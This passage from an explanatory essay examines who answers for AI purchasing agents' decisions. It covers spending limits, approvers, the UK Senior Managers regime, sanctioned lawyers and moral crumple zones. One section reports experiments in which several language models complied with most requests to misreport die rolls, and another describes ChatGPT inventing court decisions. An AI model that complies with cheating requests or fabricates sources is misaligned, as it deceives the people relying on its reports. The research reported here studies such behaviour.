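For decisions below the threshold, the person who set the limits answers for how far the agent may act alone, and the agent's owner, who runs it from day to day, answers for how well it works. Above the threshold, the approver answers for the decision, but the owner still answers for the information the agent gave the approver. At the medicines maker, the chief operating officer set the limits, the purchasing systems manager owns the agent, and the delegation matrix lists the approvers.

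### A wrong order and a bad contract

Suppose the agent orders €2,400 of pipette tips that do not fit the laboratory's pipettes, and the supplier will not take them back. Nobody approved the order, because it was below the €2,500 limit.

The chief operating officer has to explain why the agent could spend that much without approval. The relevant record is the calculation behind the limit. Assuming a 1% error rate, the company calculated that reviewing an order of this size would cost more than it saved. It knowingly accepted an occasional loss like this one, so a single wrong order does not show that the limit was a mistake.

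The systems manager has to explain why the agent chose these tips, using the order log, the catalogue page it read and the version of the AI model it used. The manager must also check for a pattern. If the error rate were still 1%, there would be only about a 2% chance of six or more wrong orders in the last 200. If the true rate is 3%, the break-even amount is only about €830. An owner who saw six wrong orders and told nobody has more to answer for than the person who set the limit.

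A year into the €60,000 carton contract, the production department switches to a smaller pack, and the cartons no longer fit. The company cannot leave the contract, so it owes €40,000 for cartons it can't use.

| Person (invented example) | What they must explain | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Why a three-year commitment made sense | The approval request and the director's written reason |
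| Head of legal | Why the company accepted a contract it could not leave | The contract with legal's comments |
| Systems manager | Why the request did not mention the new pack | The agent's log and the list of files it could read |
| Chief operating officer | Why nobody had to ask the production department | The delegation matrix and its past versions |

One phone call would have prevented the loss if the production plan already showed the new pack when the director signed, but the company was unlucky if the production department thought of the new pack six months later. The records must therefore show what people could have known at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly.

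This division of accountability also gives whoever sets the limit a reason to set it too low. With a limit of €100, the purchasing manager would have to review almost all of the agent's 10,000 payments a year, which at 20 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours. The chief operating officer would no longer answer for wrong orders, but the manager could not check them properly. Whoever sets the limit should therefore answer for the workload it creates, as well as for losses on payments below it.

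### Liability, discipline and blame

"Who is responsible?" can be a question about the company's legal liability, a person's professional or regulatory liability, discipline within the firm, or moral blame. Each has its own judge and its own test:

| Kind of responsibility | Who judges | Usual test | The carton contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability of the company | A court | Did the company agree to this, or wrongfully cause harm? | The company owes the €40,000 |
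| Professional or regulatory liability | A regulator or professional body | Did the person fall below the standard for their role? | Possibly the head of legal, if the legal work was incompetent |
| Discipline | The employer | Did the employee break a rule or neglect a duty? | The finance director, if they skipped a required check |
| Moral blame | Anyone | Could the person have known better and acted differently? | Anyone who knew about the new pack and kept quiet |

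The party that is legally liable for a decision is often not the person who is blamed or disciplined for it. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's mistake, but the tribunal did not need to find an employee at fault. The medicines maker likewise owes the carton supplier the same amount whether or not it dismisses the finance director. Personal consequences also vary by role. A Qualified Person can lose the right to certify medicines, but a purchasing manager usually doesn't need a licence and so can't be penalised in that way.

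### The UK Senior Managers Regime

British financial regulation goes furthest in holding named people responsible for decisions. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed in 2016. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the regime is meant to protect consumers and markets by upholding individual accountability.

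Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that part of the business, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove they had taken those steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect. When senior managers delegate, they must choose an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively. An AI agent is not a person, so the manager will usually need to put someone in charge of it.

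Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of the British bank TSB in 2018, when it moved its customers to a new IT platform. The platform failed, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly oversaw the supplier running the platform. A senior manager who accepts a vendor's word that its AI agent is ready could face the same criticism. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard concludes from past cases about IT systems that boards and senior managers must carefully consider what they intend to use an AI tool for.

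It is less clear how much checking is enough. *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), an article by the AI vendor Aveni, reports that David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to state by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers.

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. They cover governance and accountability, the treatment of customers, and operational resilience, as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objected in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

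The FCA followed in November with a statement specifically about agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that accountability stays with the regulated firm and its senior management, whether the firm builds the agent or buys it. Firms must also consider how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have given an agent. Separate advice to consumers describes several ways to grant that authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within set limits.

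The FCA says it is reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding of the AI systems they are accountable for, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). It was responding to some in the industry who say it is unfair to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. The FCA has the better argument as long as it means understanding what the agent may do, how it fails and who can stop it. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model chose a particular word, so requiring such an explanation would in effect ban agents built on these models. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, add that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything personally.

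The regulators have fined only a handful of senior managers under the regime, perhaps because managers have become more careful or because these cases are hard to prove. The rules may change, because a pending bill would remove much of the detail from the statute and let the regulators write it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

US federal courts have long treated a lawyer's signature as a promise that the lawyer has made reasonable enquiries into the law and facts. Generative AI has tested that promise, because it can invent court decisions that look real.

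In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. His lawyer Steven Schwartz researched the case with ChatGPT. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing in March 2023. LoDuca had not read the decisions it cited, several of which did not exist. When Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers to supply copies of the decisions, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up.

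In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake decisions. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools. The lawyers had made things much worse by defending the decisions after they had reason to doubt them, and he indicated that they would have been in a very different position if they had confessed early.

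Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about material that AI invented, and by November 2025 it had grown to more than 500 entries. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. She removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar. One had added citations from ChatGPT, and the other two had let the filings go out under their names without checking them.

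The rising count does not prove that sanctions have failed, because many more people now use AI for legal work, and opponents and judges have learnt to look for invented citations. Many of the entries concern people without a lawyer, who have no licence to lose. If the number of filings written with AI grew twentyfold while cases of invented citations grew tenfold, the rate would have halved. Nobody has published a reliable count of filings written with AI, so the effect of sanctions on lawyers' conduct is unknown.

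Small fines may do little to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose checking a filing would take a lawyer an hour, worth $300, and skipping the check brings a 1% chance of a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is only $50. Lawyers who care about their clients or reputation will check anyway, but the fine alone gives the others little reason to. Courts could give them more reason by requiring lawyers to attach copies of the decisions they cite, which would make an invented one much easier to find.

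### The moral crumple zone

LoDuca could have looked up the cases, but other people get blamed for systems they could barely control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

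One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the reactor's emergency cooling. A valve had stuck open but looked closed on the control panel, because the panel's light showed only whether the valve had received power to open. The operators made a serious mistake, but the designers of the panel had made it much more likely.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the employee behind the wheel. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its operators poorly. Uber had earlier cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Vasquez deserved some blame, but so did the people who had relied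 on one person to stay alert through hours of watching a car drive itself.

Matters would get worse if a company stopped naming individuals. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, describes how people early in a process do less analysis because an agent helps them, while people later in it assume that someone has already checked. Verification becomes "everyone's responsibility and no one's explicit task". If the carton contract needs approval from "the purchasing team", each member can reasonably think that another has read it. The medicines maker still needs to name one person and make sure that this person can do the job.

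### When it is fair to blame the approver

Blaming an approver amounts to saying, "You should have stopped this." That is fair only if the person was entitled to stop it, could have discovered the problem, had time to look, and could refuse in practice. If a condition was missing, whoever should have provided it has to answer for that:

| Condition | Question about the carton contract (invented example) | Who answers if it was missing |
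|---|---|---|
| Authority | Was the director entitled to reject or change the contract? | The chief operating officer, who wrote the matrix |
| Information | Could the director have found out about the new pack? | The systems manager, if the agent left out a plan it had read |
| Time | Could the director read the contract before the deadline? | The chief operating officer, who determines how many cases each approver gets |
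| Power to refuse | Could the director say no without being punished for it? | Whoever applied the pressure |

A person can have authority over a decision without having the power to refuse it. A director, for example, may have the right to reject a contract but know that the chief executive removes people who "slow things down".

Approvers who avoid information are still responsible for what they approve. A director who never opens a contract has chosen not to know what it says. A director who receives thirty contracts a day should report in writing that nobody can read that many. If someone ignores that report, they are mainly to blame for the mistakes the director then misses.

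Even when all four conditions hold, a missed error does not prove carelessness. If the purchasing manager catches 80% of wrong invoices in a seeded-flaw test, they will miss one in five of them on an ordinary day. If a company punishes every miss, its approvers will soon refuse everything. It is fairer to ask whether the manager did the required checks.

### What delegation does to the person who delegates

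So far the question has been who should answer for an agent's actions. Delegating to a machine may also change how honestly people behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, asked participants to report ten rolls of a die, for one US cent per point. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it. The two main experiments, with about 1,400 people in all, gave almost the same results:

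| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People were more likely to ask for cheating the less explicit they had to be. Turning a dial towards profit lets someone leave the method to the machine, whereas writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" is plainly ordering a lie. The study measured honesty differently for each interface, but its main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers participants reported.

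In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating in the die game. They asked human helpers to cheat about as often as they asked machines. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating in the die game and a second game about declaring income for tax, although refusing cost them money. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests in the die game, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed right after the user's instructions, reduced cheating most, while general reminders about fairness were less effective.

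These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current agents may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny, and people might behave better when a supplier's livelihood is at stake. But a limit-setter who tells a purchasing agent to "cut packaging costs by 10%" is doing something close to setting the dial. That person should write down which methods are off limits, such as inventing a rival offer, and should answer for the goal if the agent cheats to reach it. Köbis and colleagues note that delegation to machines may leave more evidence than delegation to people, which would make the instruction easier to trace.

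People may also use an agent to avoid an uncomfortable choice. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked more than 5,600 people to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A for seven. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the choice to either an AI system or another person, whichever they had been randomly assigned. In the first study, 17% of those offered the AI system delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI system and 18.3% to a person.

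Participants who delegated rated their own responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and a further 0.24 points lower if the delegate was an AI system. They may have felt less responsible before they delegated, so this difference does not show that delegating made them feel less responsible.

When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, delegation to the AI system rose from 26% to 30%, while delegation to a person fell from 21% to 16%. Participants who could delegate to the AI system rated its moral abilities higher when the choice was real. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people talk themselves into trusting AI to pass on the burden. The participants' own explanations fit this account less well. In the first study, 44% of those who chose the AI system said it would decide better, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. The 44% may have been deceiving themselves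 or may simply have believed it. Most participants in every group made the choice themselves.

This is a reason for the medicines maker to leave unpleasant decisions, such as discipline, to a named person. A personnel manager who dreads a disciplinary conversation might be tempted to let the agent decide, and might then feel less need to check whether the decision was right.

### Giving each job a name

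PwC Singapore, a professional services firm and one of IMDA's case studies, uses three AI agents to draft research sections for internal reports. It divides the work among a use case owner, a risk team, its "AI Factory" of developers, and the staff who use the drafts. The World Economic Forum's playbook has similar roles for agents that act in live systems:

| Job | PwC Singapore | World Economic Forum | Medicines maker (invented example) |
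|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the agent is for | Use case owner | Deployment owner | Purchasing systems manager |
| Judge the risk and set the limits | Technology risk team advises | Accountable risk owner | Chief operating officer |
| Build and maintain the agent | AI Factory | Engineering teams | IT department |
| Watch it in operation | AI Factory | On-call operations owner | Purchasing systems manager |
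| Decide single cases | Users and subject specialists | Supervisors | Approvers in the matrix |

At PwC, the AI Factory handles changes to the underlying model so that users don't have to. That is fair to reviewers, who could hardly notice a change they knew nothing about. But the agents produce a draft in seconds, and a specialist must then check its accuracy and completeness. If managers expect reports to arrive much faster as a result, the specialist may be blamed for errors they had too little time to catch. IMDA gives no figures on how long these reviews take or what errors reviewers find.

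Under the World Economic Forum's proposal, one person seeks results from the agent, another accepts its risks, and both must approve its release. This guards against an enthusiastic owner who keeps raising the agent's limit. The two will sometimes disagree, so the Forum advises companies to decide beforehand who settles disputes. Holmström proposes that the manager of the affected work own the written grant of authority, because that manager is closest to the consequences. A senior manager would approve the agent's level of autonomy before the agent could change records or write to outsiders. Both proposals are sensible, but neither comes with a test of whether companies that follow it have fewer failures.

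### Renewing and withdrawing authority

The person who sets an agent's limits can fairly be held responsible only while the agent still resembles the one they authorised. The World Economic Forum therefore recommends regular reviews, with an extra review after an incident or when the agent's tools, tasks or surroundings change. Holmström also recommends a review when company policy changes or when there is an unexplained shift in how often people overrule the agent. After a review, the company may renew the agent's authority, narrow it, suspend it or return the work to people. It should raise that authority only with new evidence and new signatures.

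The medicines maker could make every grant of authority expire after a year. Grants should not renew automatically, for the same reason that the temperature software's contract should not. A sudden lapse would also be a problem, because the purchasing manager would have to review all of the agent's payments, about 200 a week, which would take 67 hours. The chief operating officer should get a reminder two months before the authority expires, and a named deputy should be able to extend it for a few weeks. A new chief operating officer should review and sign the existing limits, so that the person in the job has agreed to them.

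Stopping the agent's spending should be easier than restarting it, as with the filling line. Any approver who sees something wrong should be able to suspend spending at once, but only the limit-setter should be able to restore it.

When the company retires an agent, it must cancel the agent's passwords and standing orders and reassign its unfinished work. Otherwise a forgotten order could keep buying gloves after the agent's owner has moved to another job. The company must also keep the agent's records for years, because a fault in the carton contract may not appear until its third year. By then the systems manager may have left, and the log may be the only account of what the agent told the finance director.
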